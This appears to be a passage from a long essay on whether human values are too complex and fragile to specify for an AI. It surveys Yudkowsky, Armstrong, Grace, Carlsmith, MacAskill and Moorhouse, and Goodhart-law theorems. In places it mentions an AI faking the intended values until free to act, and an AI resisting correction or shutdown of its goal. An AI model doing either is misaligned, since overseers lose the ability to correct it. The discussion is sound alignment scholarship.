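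Psychology experiments were cited as stronger evidence than intuition. In one, men looked at photographs of two women and chose the more attractive face. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked them to explain their choice. Few noticed the switch, and the rest readily gave reasons for preferring a face they had just rejected. One praised a woman's smile after choosing a solemn face. In another study, a patient whose brain hemispheres no longer communicated got up when the word "walk" was shown to his right hemisphere, then explained that he was going to get a drink.

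Muehlhauser and Helm also cited findings that the smell of fresh bread, a faint bad smell or a feeling of cleanliness can affect moral judgements. Such effects have often failed to replicate, so these findings deserve less weight.

All this suggests that people are poor at reporting their own motives, which is a good reason not to ask a few programmers to write down human values from memory. But a rule people can't report may still be short. For example, someone running to catch a high ball seems to follow a fairly simple rule about how the ball moves across their field of view, though few people who do it could state the rule.

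Neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make choices, gives more direct evidence about complexity. Researchers had found primate neurons whose firing rates represent how valuable each available action seems. At least two processes contribute to these values. One favors actions that worked before, and the other predicts an action's results. The brain may also add up separate values for an object's properties. It values things relative to a reference point that shifts with attention and ownership.

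Muehlhauser and Helm concluded that the values in our brains are changeable, complex and hard to specify. The studies they cited show that several mechanisms are involved in valuing, but not how much information it takes to describe the values themselves. But they also raised the possibility that the forward-looking process might contain a fairly consistent utility function, which habit and other crude processes prevent people from acting on. If people would disown those cruder influences, their remaining values could be simpler than their behaviour.

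### A limit from the genome

None of this evidence gives a number of bits. Genetics does supply an upper limit for one part of human values, the part that people inherit through their DNA. The 2022 paper *The complete sequence of a human genome* reports 3,054,815,472 base pairs of nuclear DNA. The Y chromosome, which that sequence lacked, brings the total to about 3.1 billion. Each base is one of four chemical letters, so it takes 2 bits to record:

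3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits = 775 megabytes

That is slightly more than fits on a compact disc. (Each person's second copy of the genome is so similar to the first that it adds little.) The DNA people inherit cannot contain more information than this about what to want.

The true figure could be far smaller. The same DNA also has to specify the liver, the skeleton and the immune system. Repetitive sequences make up 53.9 per cent of the genome, according to *Recent insights into crosstalk between genetic parasites and their host genome* (2022), and a program can save space by describing a repeated sequence once. Much of the rest may do nothing important. One sign that DNA matters is that natural selection has tended to remove changes to it. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, found this sign in 8.2 per cent of the genome, which would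 fill about 64 megabytes. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* (2023) estimates the share at about 13 per cent, or roughly 100 megabytes, from a comparison of 240 species. The bases with the strongest signs of constraint in that comparison would fill only 25 megabytes.

Yudkowsky had tried to derive a 25-megabyte limit from theory in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). If two parents have four children and two of them survive to breed, selection eliminates half the possibilities, which is one bit of information per generation. Copying errors affect about one base in 100 million per generation, and removing each harmful error takes one death on average. Yudkowsky reasoned that selection could therefore protect at most 100 million meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes at 2 bits each.

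He then wrote a simulation to check this, but it didn't give the result he expected. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often wrote about these questions, rewrote the program and found that the amount of information selection could maintain rose with the inverse square of the error rate. If that were true in general, the whole genome could be meaningful. Yudkowsky asked readers not to cite his calculation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also objected that the argument confused two senses of information. Selection may choose only a few bits directly, but those bits interact with others that arose by chance, and many more can end up useful. The calculation's agreement with the later study's figure for strongly constrained bases is probably a coincidence, since the cut-off for "strongly" is a statistical convention.

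The 775-megabyte limit on information in the genome leaves out everything people learn. Parents, friends, religions and books shape what a person cares about, and someone with the same genome could have very different tastes and loyalties in another century. As plain text, 1,500 books of half a million characters each take up about 750 megabytes, so a lifetime of learning could add as much information as the genome contains, though only some of it would concern values.

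DNA also does nothing without a living cell to read it. A program that worked out human values from a genome would have to simulate enough chemistry to grow a brain, which would make it far too slow to use, like the program that re-runs evolution. Ordinary computers can easily store 775 megabytes, so any difficulty in specifying values comes from nobody knowing which bits to store, rather than from the number of bits.

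### Could values be simple after all?

Some people hold that value is simple. A hedonist thinks only pleasure and the absence of pain matter in the end, and might see nothing wrong with a universe full of tiny contented minds. The arguments from the Golem Genie and Frankena's list don't refute this view, because they rely on intuitions the hedonist rejects.

Hedonism would still take more than a line of code. A programmer would have to decide which physical processes count as pleasure, and whether a bigger number in a computer's memory means more pleasure. The programmer would also have to decide whether two identical minds count twice, whether to maximize the total or the average, and what to do if the universe is infinite. These open questions make a hedonist AI harder to specify than it first appears, but they arise for most other theories of value too, so they don't show that ordinary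 human values are much more complex than hedonism.

A commenter beneath Dai's *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010) linked the complexity of value to moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. Occam's razor gives us some reason to expect value to be simple if it is a basic feature of the world, but it can be as complicated as we are if it depends on how humans happen to be made. The commenter thought readers were far too confident in rejecting realism, and cited a survey in which 56.3 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards it and 27.7 per cent accepted or leaned towards its denial. Among specialists in the subject the margin was much narrower, 42.5 to 38.2 per cent. These figures are a good reason not to be certain, but they don't show how many philosophers think value is simple, because a realist can believe in many separate moral facts.

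Dai accepted that human values are complex but questioned whether an AI needs all of them. He imagined an alien with every ordinary human value plus an overwhelming desire to fill the universe with matter arranged to feel pleasure. As long as the alien could not fulfill that desire, it would behave much like a person. If it passed its values to a superintelligence, the extra desire would dominate the rest, and the resulting universe could be very simple.

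Humans might resemble the alien in that most of our desires seem easy to satisfy with the resources of a galaxy, and perhaps only a few would keep benefiting from more. Suppose that ten of someone's values can each contribute at most 1 unit, while an eleventh contributes 1 unit for every star system devoted to it. With 100 billion star systems, an AI that pursued only the eleventh would miss at most 10 units out of about 100 billion. Leaving out the other ten values would hardly matter, however complex they were.

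As Dai acknowledged, this assumes that values add up. If the eleventh value counts only to the extent that the others are satisfied, the units multiply, and an AI that ignored the others could end up with nothing. The assumption seems doubtful to me for at least some important values, because love and friendship look more like conditions for a good life than small additions to one. Dai also didn't claim to know which values would keep growing, or that those values would be simple. His argument does establish that a specification of all human values could be much longer than a specification of the part an AI needs.

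Dai also doubted that the evolutionary account applies to the values people would keep after careful thought, since many apparent values might be mere habits or impulses. He thought he might eventually give up boredom, for example. He could find only one reason to object to a future in which everyone could enjoy the same thing over and over, which was that people like to show that they enjoy a challenge, and he didn't want to base his real preferences on that. Muehlhauser and Helm similarly allowed that the values people would hold after ideal reflection "might be simpler and easier to specify". An early entry on the wiki of LessWrong, a site where Yudkowsky published many of his essays, concedes that the morally relevant values could form a manageable subset of everything people want.

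Defenders of complexity replied that some complicated values would survive reflection because the people who hold them would want to keep them. Someone who loves particular people and wants varied experiences will usually want to keep loving those people and seeking variety, and will be wary of any argument for giving that up. But mistaken beliefs can also be hard to revise, and that is no reason to keep them. The outcome of reflection may depend on where a person starts. Someone already drawn to simple principles might arrive at a simple theory, while an equally thoughtful person might end up with something close to Frankena's list.

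If reflection does simplify values, an AI would need less information about them, but building it would not necessarily take less research. Someone would still have to do the reflecting, or find a reliable way for an AI to do it, before anyone could write down the simpler values. Until then, even a person whose values will turn out to be simple has only a complicated mixture of intuitions and doubts to work from.

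A short specification might still exist without anyone having noticed it. Dai pointed out that our failure to think of a simple goal that works is only weak evidence against one, because so many goals are simple enough to write by hand. There are about 10^301 programs of 1,000 bits (the length of 125 characters of text), and people have proposed and tested only a minute fraction of them. The evolutionary account makes it unlikely that any given one of these programs closely matches human values, but it is weaker evidence about whether one of them would lead to a future that people would be glad to have.

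The thought experiments show that the short verbal formulas people have suggested, such as "maximize happiness" or "do not harm humans", fail by the standards of most people who consider them. But no one has measured the length of the shortest specification that would succeed. Proving that a certain length is enough requires a working specification of that length, and nobody has one. Proving that a certain length is too short is even harder, because no general method can find the shortest program for a given task. It would also require deciding how imperfect an adequate specification may be.

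## Why a nearly correct goal was said to lose nearly everything

According to the fragility thesis, a rough description of human values would not secure most of their benefit. If it did, even very complex values would add little to the work of making an AI friendly. In 2013 MIRI compared a goal that is 90 per cent right to a phone number with nine correct digits out of ten, which does not connect you to someone who is 90 per cent similar to Eliezer Yudkowsky. On this view friendliness is a threshold, and a 10 per cent improvement that falls short of it brings little benefit.

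Complexity makes a goal much harder to specify when every part of it is essential. Suppose a specification has 1,000 separate items and all of them must be right. If developers get each item right 99 per cent of the time, the chance that they get them all right is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. To have a 90 per cent chance of complete success, they need an error rate of about 1 in 9,500 per item. But if only ten of the items are essential, 99 per cent accuracy on those ten gives about the same chance of success. So the extra effort depends on how many values are essential, as well as on how many there are.

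The phone number comparison illustrates the thesis but doesn't support it. Phone numbers are arbitrary codes, so the number next to Yudkowsky's belongs to a stranger. But a letter with the wrong house number may still arrive a few doors away. Someone who thinks values are more like phone numbers than street addresses needs a reason, and Yudkowsky had given reasons four years earlier.

### Three minds with one value missing

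Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goal system shaping it inherits "human morals and metamorals" reliably and in detail. Metamorals are the standards people use to revise their morals. Yudkowsky described three imaginary minds, each with nearly all human values.

Yudkowsky imagined a mind with every human value except boredom, which would find the best experience it could and replay it until the end of time. He thought intelligence alone would not make a mind see this as pointless, because the human desire for constant novelty was just one algorithm that evolution happened to produce. He expected most possible optimizers to explore only as long as it was useful and then repeat the best thing they had found.

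A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each new experience lasts an hour and has a quality somewhere between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely. A mind without boredom decides in advance how many to try, then repeats the best one for the rest of its time. If it has *N* hours and tries *n* experiences, its expected total is:

n/2 + (N − n) × n/(n + 1)

The table gives the *n* that makes this total highest. The last column shows how the same life would rate for a person who values an experience only the first time and would have liked something new every hour.

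| Hours available | Hours spent on new experiences | Share of the possible value, for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 100 | 13 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 140 | 1.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,413 | 0.14% |

Over ten hours, the mind repeats a good experience much as a tourist keeps going back to a good restaurant. With the same values, it wastes nearly everything over a million hours. The example therefore depends on an agent that has a very long time or vast resources and that nobody interrupts. It also depends on repetition being nearly worthless, which not everyone accepts.

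Another mind that Yudkowsky imagines knows which feelings people enjoy most, but not that those feelings should be about anything real. It feels that it has made an important discovery or helped a friend without doing either. Leaving reality out of the goal does little harm as long as the easiest way to feel that you have helped a friend is to help one. The loss comes when the mind has the technology to produce the feeling directly and more easily.

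The last mind values everything except subjective experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky said he didn't quite know whether such a mind was possible, because consciousness still confused him. Even if it is possible, the future would lose its value only if the mind replaced conscious beings or left them no resources. A weaker machine of the same kind might just be a useful scientific instrument.

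### What "fragile" can mean

People have used "fragile" for at least three claims:

- **Missing values:** leaving one important value out of a strongly optimized goal destroys almost all value.
- **Small errors:** getting a value's weight or definition slightly wrong does the same.
- **Unsteered futures:** the future will be nearly worthless unless something with roughly human values guides it.

The three minds illustrate Yudkowsky's claim about missing values. He wrote that more than one "single blow" could shatter all value, but that not every blow would, so the list of essential values could be fairly short. MIRI's version of the boredom example comes closer to illustrating the claim about small errors. It describes an alien species that gets bored, but much less easily than people do, and that might spend most of its computing power repeating one peak experience with slightly different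 pixel colours each time.

*Value is Fragile* opens with a claim about futures that human values don't steer. Yudkowsky reasoned that valuable things come into existence because something that values them acts to create them. If nothing with such values has any influence, nothing steers the future back toward them. His picture of a future that had gone well was a galaxy of incomprehensible beings with pleasures he could never share, so he was not objecting to strangeness. But the wish for such a galaxy is itself a human value that a paperclip maximizer doesn't have.

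The claim that an unsteered future would be worthless does not depend on much optimization. Even a factory that optimizes only weakly for paperclips is unlikely to produce friendship by accident. But a paperclip goal is nowhere near human values, so the example doesn't show what a nearly correct goal would lose. The steering could also come from people, or from an AI that they can still correct. Someone can therefore accept the claim about unsteered futures and still think that a rough specification is good enough for an AI.

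The cost argument depends mostly on the claim about small errors. If only omissions were fatal, developers would need a complete list of essential values but could be fairly careless about each entry. The 2009 essay gives the claim about small errors the least support.

### How a small error could become a large one

The best general argument for this claim is called extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people aim at it. Carlsmith set out the argument informally in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). A slightly wrong goal may agree well with the right one across the situations people know, but a powerful optimizer searches a far larger range of possibilities, where the agreement may break down. If it breaks down completely, the fact that an outcome is the best possible by the wrong goal is no evidence of its real value. We should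 then expect the outcome to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, and so worthless.

Carlsmith illustrated the point with the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to the railway lines of the San Francisco Bay Area. All the trains follow the same route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so it doesn't matter which one you take. After that, one line ends in Richmond and another in Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is wrong under nearly every moral theory, but the theories differ greatly on what someone who can rearrange the universe should do.

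As Carlsmith acknowledged, this is not a proof. It doesn't show when or why the agreement breaks down, and sometimes the agreement holds. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research note, gives an example of each case. Putting a minus sign in front of a goal changes about one bit and produces the worst outcome an optimizer can reach. But for many smooth functions, a tiny change has a tiny effect. Suppose a greenhouse does best at 20 degrees and the damage is the square of the error. A controller that aims at 20.1 degrees does only 0.01 units of damage, even if it is powerful enough to hold the temperature at exactly 20.1.

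Stuart Armstrong combined both possibilities in one model in *On the fragility of values*. In the model, the correct utility function, U, has a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy, and its value equals that of the lowest component. V is the same function without autonomy. An AI that maximizes V has no reason to raise autonomy above zero, so U is probably zero in the world it creates, even though the programmers got 99 of the 100 components right.

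Armstrong then supposed that the programmers specify U correctly but add an unwanted extra goal, W, which is always between 0 and 1. Let *x* be the best outcome according to U alone, and *y* the outcome that an AI maximizing U + W picks. The AI prefers *y*, so U(*y*) + W(*y*) is at least U(*x*) + W(*x*). Rearranging gives:

U(x) − U(y) ≤ W(y) − W(x) ≤ 1

The extra goal can therefore never reduce U by more than one unit, however powerful the AI is. If a good future is worth thousands of units, the loss is trivial. Armstrong concluded that values are fragile while people are defining them, but fairly robust once a utility function contains them in full.

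W must be limited because an extra goal that counted paperclips without any maximum could outweigh U. The inequality shows that a wrong goal can do great damage only if it is badly wrong about some outcome the AI can bring about. V is such a goal, but it agrees exactly with U whenever some other component is lower than autonomy, so people could test the AI in many ordinary situations without noticing that anything was missing.

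Value is fragile in Armstrong's model because U is the minimum of its components. If U were the average of a hundred components, each between 0 and 1, an AI that ignored autonomy would lose at most 1 per cent. A commenter pointed out that, oddly, an AI using the minimum would have to reject a change that multiplied 999 components by a thousand if it also lowered the remaining one, already the smallest, by a thousandth of a per cent. Human values are probably somewhere between these extremes. Most people would not give up all friendship for any amount of beauty, but they do accept a little less of one for a lot more of the other.

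Another commenter objected that a value can survive without being in the goal. Nobody is trying to maximize carbon dioxide, yet the modern world produces plenty of it, and an AI might likewise produce autonomy because it was useful for something else. Armstrong replied that such luck is rare, since industry mass-produces only a few of all the possible molecules. That seems right for a powerful AI that has better tools than free people, though less so for one that still depends on human cooperation. (Later theorems about goals that omit some attributes state more exactly when an omission does harm.)

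One half of Armstrong's result is that a project with a correct definition of human values could tolerate some contamination. That half matters less for the cost of friendliness, because producing the definition was supposed to be the expensive part.

### Faces without noses

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, doubted that a real AI would make the kind of mistake these examples describe. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, pointed out that leaving out boredom means setting a whole component of human values to zero. It would be odd to call human faces fragile because a face without a nose doesn't look right. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, and an adult writing down human values from memory might forget boredom. A system that learns from many examples rarely makes errors like that. Grace showed eight computer-generated faces, not specially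 selected, and all of them looked like people. (She had once seen a face made of neon green goo, but guessed that developers could make such failures very rare.)

She also could not think of a slight difference between two utility functions that would be catastrophic. She found it hard to see why an AI would ruin the future if it had a marginally different concept of justice, or cared a little too much about satisfaction compared with joy. On her account, the AI's values only need to be close enough to the intended ones, and more training data should bring them closer. She allowed one serious exception. An AI that understood its situation might pretend to have the intended values until it was free to act, and its real values could then be almost anything.

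There are two good replies to the comparison with faces. First, a face generator produces typical faces, whereas an optimizer looks for the outcome that scores highest. When researchers adjusted an image to excite part of a neural network as much as possible, with no other constraint, they often got patterns of noise that people could not recognize as anything. A learned model of human values could similarly be accurate about ordinary lives and wrong about the extreme future it rates highest. Second, people are much better at noticing a bad face than a bad future, particularly if the future looks attractive.

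These replies don't refute Grace's main point, which is that the missing-boredom example is poor evidence about a system that learned its values from data. But they show that a low rate of visible errors in ordinary cases isn't enough, because a strong optimizer may search for the cases in which the errors are large.

The strength of the optimizers will depend partly on what customers want to buy. Grace argued that if a slightly wrong goal makes a relentless maximizer disastrous, it should also make weaker versions annoying and expensive to use. Customers who can't state their wishes exactly would then prefer a system that pursues goals less thoroughly, much as many employers prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. She expected customers to choose somewhat stronger optimizers than would be best for society, since some of the harm falls on other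 people.

In an earlier post, *But exactly how complex and fragile* (2019), Grace emphasized that laws, social pressure and campaigners already correct many powerful processes whose aims differ from ours. It wasn't obvious to her that an imperfect AI would be worse than what these forces already handle. Her largest remaining worry was that AI would gain power faster than people could correct it, and that its somewhat wrong values would become permanent. She thought that even then we might recognize the result as a "wondrous utopia", though not the very best one.

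A commenter on Armstrong's post made a similar point with another phone number. Someone who memorizes twelve digits before writing them down will probably make a mistake, but they probably won't if they write each digit as they hear it and can ask for corrections. On this view, the fragility comes from trying to program all of human values at once. This is a good answer to MIRI's comparison as long as people can still notice mistakes and correct the AI. But an AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to stop them from changing it. If it succeeds, the developers can't make the corrections they planned, and they are in the same position as someone who wrote down all twelve digits from memory.

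### Whether other people's values would also fail

The extremal Goodhart argument isn't restricted to machines, so Carlsmith asked whether it also counts against most humans. Some of his friends would be happy with a universe that repeated the best experience forever, or in which people lived in experience machines. By the standards of *Value is Fragile*, those friends would destroy nearly everything of value if they got their way. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, have a lot in common with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might empty it.

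One answer is that people would agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith considered this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody had properly defended. Many people mainly want good things for themselves and their families, and two complete egoists have incompatible goals even if their psychology is identical. If reflection doesn't lead people to agree, the argument pushes each of us towards the conclusion that only our own values are safe, and only our current ones, since a book or a love affair could soon change them.

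Carlsmith did not accept that conclusion. He thought that very many humans, if they controlled the future, would make it far better than a future of paperclips. A reader of the essay argued that if every powerful being with different values made the world worse for us, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too, yet few people would prefer a world of 800 million people to one of 8 billion on those grounds. Grace had described human values as a region in which different people occupy different points, and suggested that even one person might end up at different points depending on how their reflection went. An AI whose values fell within that region would be no worse for most of us than another person controlling the future.

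MIRI also accepted some variation, though only among the programmers. It hoped that if two projects both succeeded in making an AI work out human values for itself, the results would be about equally good even if one project's researchers were 20 per cent kinder. The programmers' own opinions would then matter less, but this depends on the AI's method of idealizing human values producing similar results from slightly different starting points. If the method instead magnified small differences, it would be as fragile as a list of values.

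Carlsmith thought the danger came largely from imagining one agent that takes control of everything and then optimizes as hard as it can. People have never needed identical values to live together, because laws, rivals and limited power keep any one person from pursuing their goals to extremes. He did not think that having several powerful AIs would be enough to solve the problem, since AIs that make staples and AIs that make thumb-tacks could divide the universe between them and leave no place for people. Something good must have enough power to protect itself, though this takes much less power than controlling everything.

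The extra work needed to make an AI friendly depends considerably on whether the AI shares power. An AI that would rule unopposed forever may need a nearly perfect goal, a standard that perhaps no human would meet. A roughly correct goal could be acceptable in an AI that shares power with people and other AIs, provided the balance of power lasts.

### The best futures as a narrow target

In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organization Forethought argue that the best futures are a narrow target even if humanity survives and everyone becomes rich. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of a best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future falls short if a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction would be better.

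MacAskill and Moorhouse's test case is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people, with no war, almost no suffering and a restored natural world. Even this society could have a serious moral flaw that its inhabitants don't notice, just as slave-owning societies often saw nothing wrong with slavery. The inhabitants might own digital minds that could have lived much better lives. They might have the wrong theory of wellbeing, and fill other planets with blissful machines when achievement and friendship matter more, or the reverse.

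They suggest that the value of the future may be a product of several factors. For example, six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.021. If five independent factors are each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the expected product is 1/2⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores about 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48, fourteen times as much.

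This product model makes the claim about missing values precise, but it implies less loss from small errors. If six factors are each 5 per cent below their maximum, the product is still 74 per cent of its maximum. Small errors destroy nearly all the value only when there are many factors. With a hundred factors each 5 per cent too low, the product is about 0.6 per cent of its maximum. The number of such factors in human values is as uncertain as their total length.

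MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that most plausible moral theories are "fussy", meaning they count few futures as mostly great. If value grows in proportion to resources, a perfect society that filled only our galaxy would miss nearly all the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. A mostly great future would also have to put those resources to the best possible use, which may be far better than the second best.

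Forethought finds that a theory with an upper limit on value is often no more forgiving than one without. Suppose one happy star system gets halfway to the limit, bad things count as much as good ones, and the theory totals the two separately. A civilization of 10²² stars could then lose half of all possible value from one star's worth of bad things. Only a small group of theories avoids this problem, chiefly those that subtract bad from good before applying a fairly low limit to the difference humanity makes. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider those theories implausible for other reasons.

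Like Yudkowsky, they conclude that one flaw can remove most of the value and that good intentions don't guarantee success. But they allow that people might still converge on the right values or reach a good compromise. They share Yudkowsky's fear of losing what people now care about, but they also worry about keeping it, because a society that held on to early twenty-first-century values could miss centuries of moral progress.

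The most important difference is that Yudkowsky's failed futures are worthless, whereas a future that falls short of "mostly great" may be wonderful. In the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026), Moorhouse warned against imagining that a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value must be barren. Such a future might be our own world without any pain. A Friendly AI only has to reliably produce outcomes that humans would judge good, and most people would surely judge the common-sense utopia to be good. So even if the best futures are a very narrow target, a Friendly AI would not necessarily need a nearly perfect goal.

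## Mathematical models of optimizing an incomplete goal

The informal arguments for fragility do not specify in what way a goal must be wrong, how the parts of value combine, or how much the AI can change. Several later papers specify these details and prove theorems that support parts of the fragility thesis, under assumptions that may not hold for human values.

### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 remark about monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to control something. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark, and Marilyn Strathern popularized the general version, which applies to any measure that people aim at.

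*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. Regressional Goodhart occurs when the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated. For example, a basketball team that picks players by height alone won't get the best ones. Extremal Goodhart, the mechanism behind the general argument for fragility, occurs when optimization leads to unusual cases where the correlation no longer holds. Causal Goodhart occurs when raising the measure doesn't advance the goal. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when other agents exploit the measure for their own ends.

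The harm that an imperfect measure does depends on its largest errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analysed a very simple model:

M = G + ξ

Here G is the real value of an option, ξ is a random error and M is the measured score. Suppose G and ξ follow bell curves of the same width, both centred on 0. On average, an option's real value is then only half its score. Picking higher scores still helps, because an option that scores 20 is worth about 10, while one that scores 10 is worth about 5.

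The result changes if very large errors are more common than very large real values, because the highest scores belong mostly to options with very large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that M and G can be negatively correlated among the top scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak regime, where further optimization is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful.

### Leaving out part of what people value

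Errors can also come from leaving something out of the goal. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) described the world by L numbers called attributes, each measuring something a person wants more of. The person's utility, U, rises with every attribute. A robot pursues a proxy goal that includes only J < L of the attributes. Resources are limited, so a state *s* is possible only if C(*s*) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute *i* has a lowest possible level, bᵢ.

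Their Theorem 1 concerns the attributes that the proxy omits. If the robot's improvements settle at some final state *s**, every omitted attribute *k* ends up at its minimum:

s*ₖ = bₖ

The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the robot would not have finished optimizing.

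Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrated the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to optimize only revenue and engagement. True utility rises for a while and then falls quickly, and the same happens with any other pair of attributes.

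Suppose the attributes cannot fall below 0 and start at (1, 1, 7, 7). Their squares already add up to 100, so the system can raise the first two only by lowering the others. If it keeps the first two equal at *a* and the last two equal at *b*, then a² + b² = 50. The table shows results along this path, including for a variant in which true utility is the product of the four attributes.

| Measured attributes (*a*) | Omitted attributes (*b*) | Proxy (2*a*) | True utility as a sum | True utility as a product |
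|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 49 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 | 369 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 625 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 | 504 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 | 49 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 0 |

The turning point comes where the four attributes are equal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explained such turning points by an attribute's "sensitivity", which is how much utility a small increase adds relative to the resources it uses up:

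(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

When utility is the sum of the attributes, resources spent on attribute i add utility at a rate of 1/(2sᵢ) per unit, where sᵢ is the attribute's current level. At the start, this rate is 1/2 for the measured attributes, revenue and engagement, and 1/14 for the omitted ones, diversity and well-being, so resources do seven times as much good when they go to the measured attributes. Once revenue and engagement rise above 5, resources would do more good going to diversity and well-being, but the system keeps taking them away.

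The loss from the same omission depends heavily on how values combine. If they are added, the website ends 12 per cent below where it started, but if they are multiplied, the last 1 per cent of growth in the proxy takes the product from its starting value of 49 to zero.

The loss also depends on how low the omitted attributes can fall, which is the subject of Theorem 2. It uses the set of states that are affordable and have at least some chosen utility *u*:

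{*s* : C(*s*) ≤ 0 and U(*s*) ≥ *u*}

The condition is that this set is compact for every *u*. Roughly, this means nobody can keep changing the world in any one direction without running out of resources or pushing utility below *u*. By the theorem, the condition holds exactly when leaving attributes out of the proxy can make true utility arbitrarily low. More precisely, for every level *u*, every proxy of this kind and every omitted attribute *k*, there is some number B such that if bₖ < B, optimizing the proxy eventually takes true utility down to *u* or lower and keeps it there.

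An example from Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, shows how this works. People value happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*. True utility is x + y, the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy includes only happiness. If the world starts at (3, 3), true utility is 6. The outcome depends on the lowest level that beauty can reach:

| Lowest possible beauty | Final happiness | Final true utility |
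|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −2 | 4.30 | 2.30 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Lowering beauty from 0 to −100 gains only 0.07 units of happiness. The optimizer does so anyway because its goal does not include beauty.

Theorem 2 therefore shows that an omission can do unlimited harm only if the omitted attribute can get bad enough. This is plausible for freedom from pain, since there may be room for much more pain. It is less clear for variety, because a world can't have less variety than none. A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer also objected that the paper assumes without justification that utility always rises with every attribute. People want a room to be warm, for example, but only up to a point.

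### When an omission makes things worse

Neth argued that the condition in Theorem 2 is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it holds in the example of happiness and beauty, where optimizing happiness alone can still be an improvement. If the world starts at (2, 2), and beauty can't fall below 0, true utility rises from 4 to 4.25. The condition is too strong because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Rescaling the utilities in the example to lie between 0 and 1 would make the condition fail, but it wouldn't change which states are better than others, and the optimizer would still sacrifice all the beauty.

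Neth proposed two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every best possible state, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and every possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present.

Given Theorem 1, Minimal Balance implies that fully optimizing the proxy misses the best outcome, and Actual Balance implies that it is worse than doing nothing. Neither requires utility to fall without limit.

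The four-attribute example meets Minimal Balance whether utility is the sum or the product of the attributes. It meets Actual Balance only if utility is the product, since a single zero then makes utility zero. If utility is the sum, a world with no diversity but 5.77 of every other attribute would have a utility of 17.3, above the initial 16. The system still lowers utility in that case because it eliminates well-being too. Actual Balance therefore guarantees harm but isn't necessary for it.

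Neth's framework also gives a way to value a complete goal. The "ideal proxy loss" is the best possible utility minus the utility that the proxy leads to. Finding and using the true utility function is worthwhile if it costs less than this. In the four-attribute example, the ideal loss is 20 − 14.1 = 5.9 if values add up, and the full 625 if they multiply. The "actual proxy loss", measured from the starting point, is only 1.9 or 49. A developer who compares the AI with doing nothing will therefore see less reason to develop a complete goal than one who compares it with the best AI possible. These figures measure the benefit of a complete goal, not the cost of producing one.

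A designer may avoid the loss without writing down a complete goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this works if the designer keeps changing the proxy and the robot leaves every attribute outside the current proxy unchanged. At each step, the proxy should contain the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), the designer could first let the robot trade only the first attribute against the third, giving (5, 1, 5, 7). Trading the second against the fourth then gives (5, 5, 5, 5), the best possible state if total value is the sum of the attributes.

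Neth objected that this requires the designer to measure every attribute at some point, and to know how much each one matters. People use proxies because they can't do that. A less demanding strategy is to stop the AI whenever things start getting worse, then look for a better proxy. This works only if people notice the decline in time and the AI lets them switch it off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell likewise required that the robot not hinder changes to its goal, and that it not change the world faster than people can react.

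All these results describe the end of a long optimization process, and don't establish how soon the damage arrives. They also apply only to proxies that omit an attribute entirely. Neth pointed out that a proxy may instead include every attribute in a simplified form. For example, if the true utility is a weighted sum and nobody knows the weights, a designer might weight all the attributes equally. Such a proxy omits no attributes, so Theorem 1 doesn't imply that optimizing it will drive any of them to their minimum.

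### Errors that a test can miss

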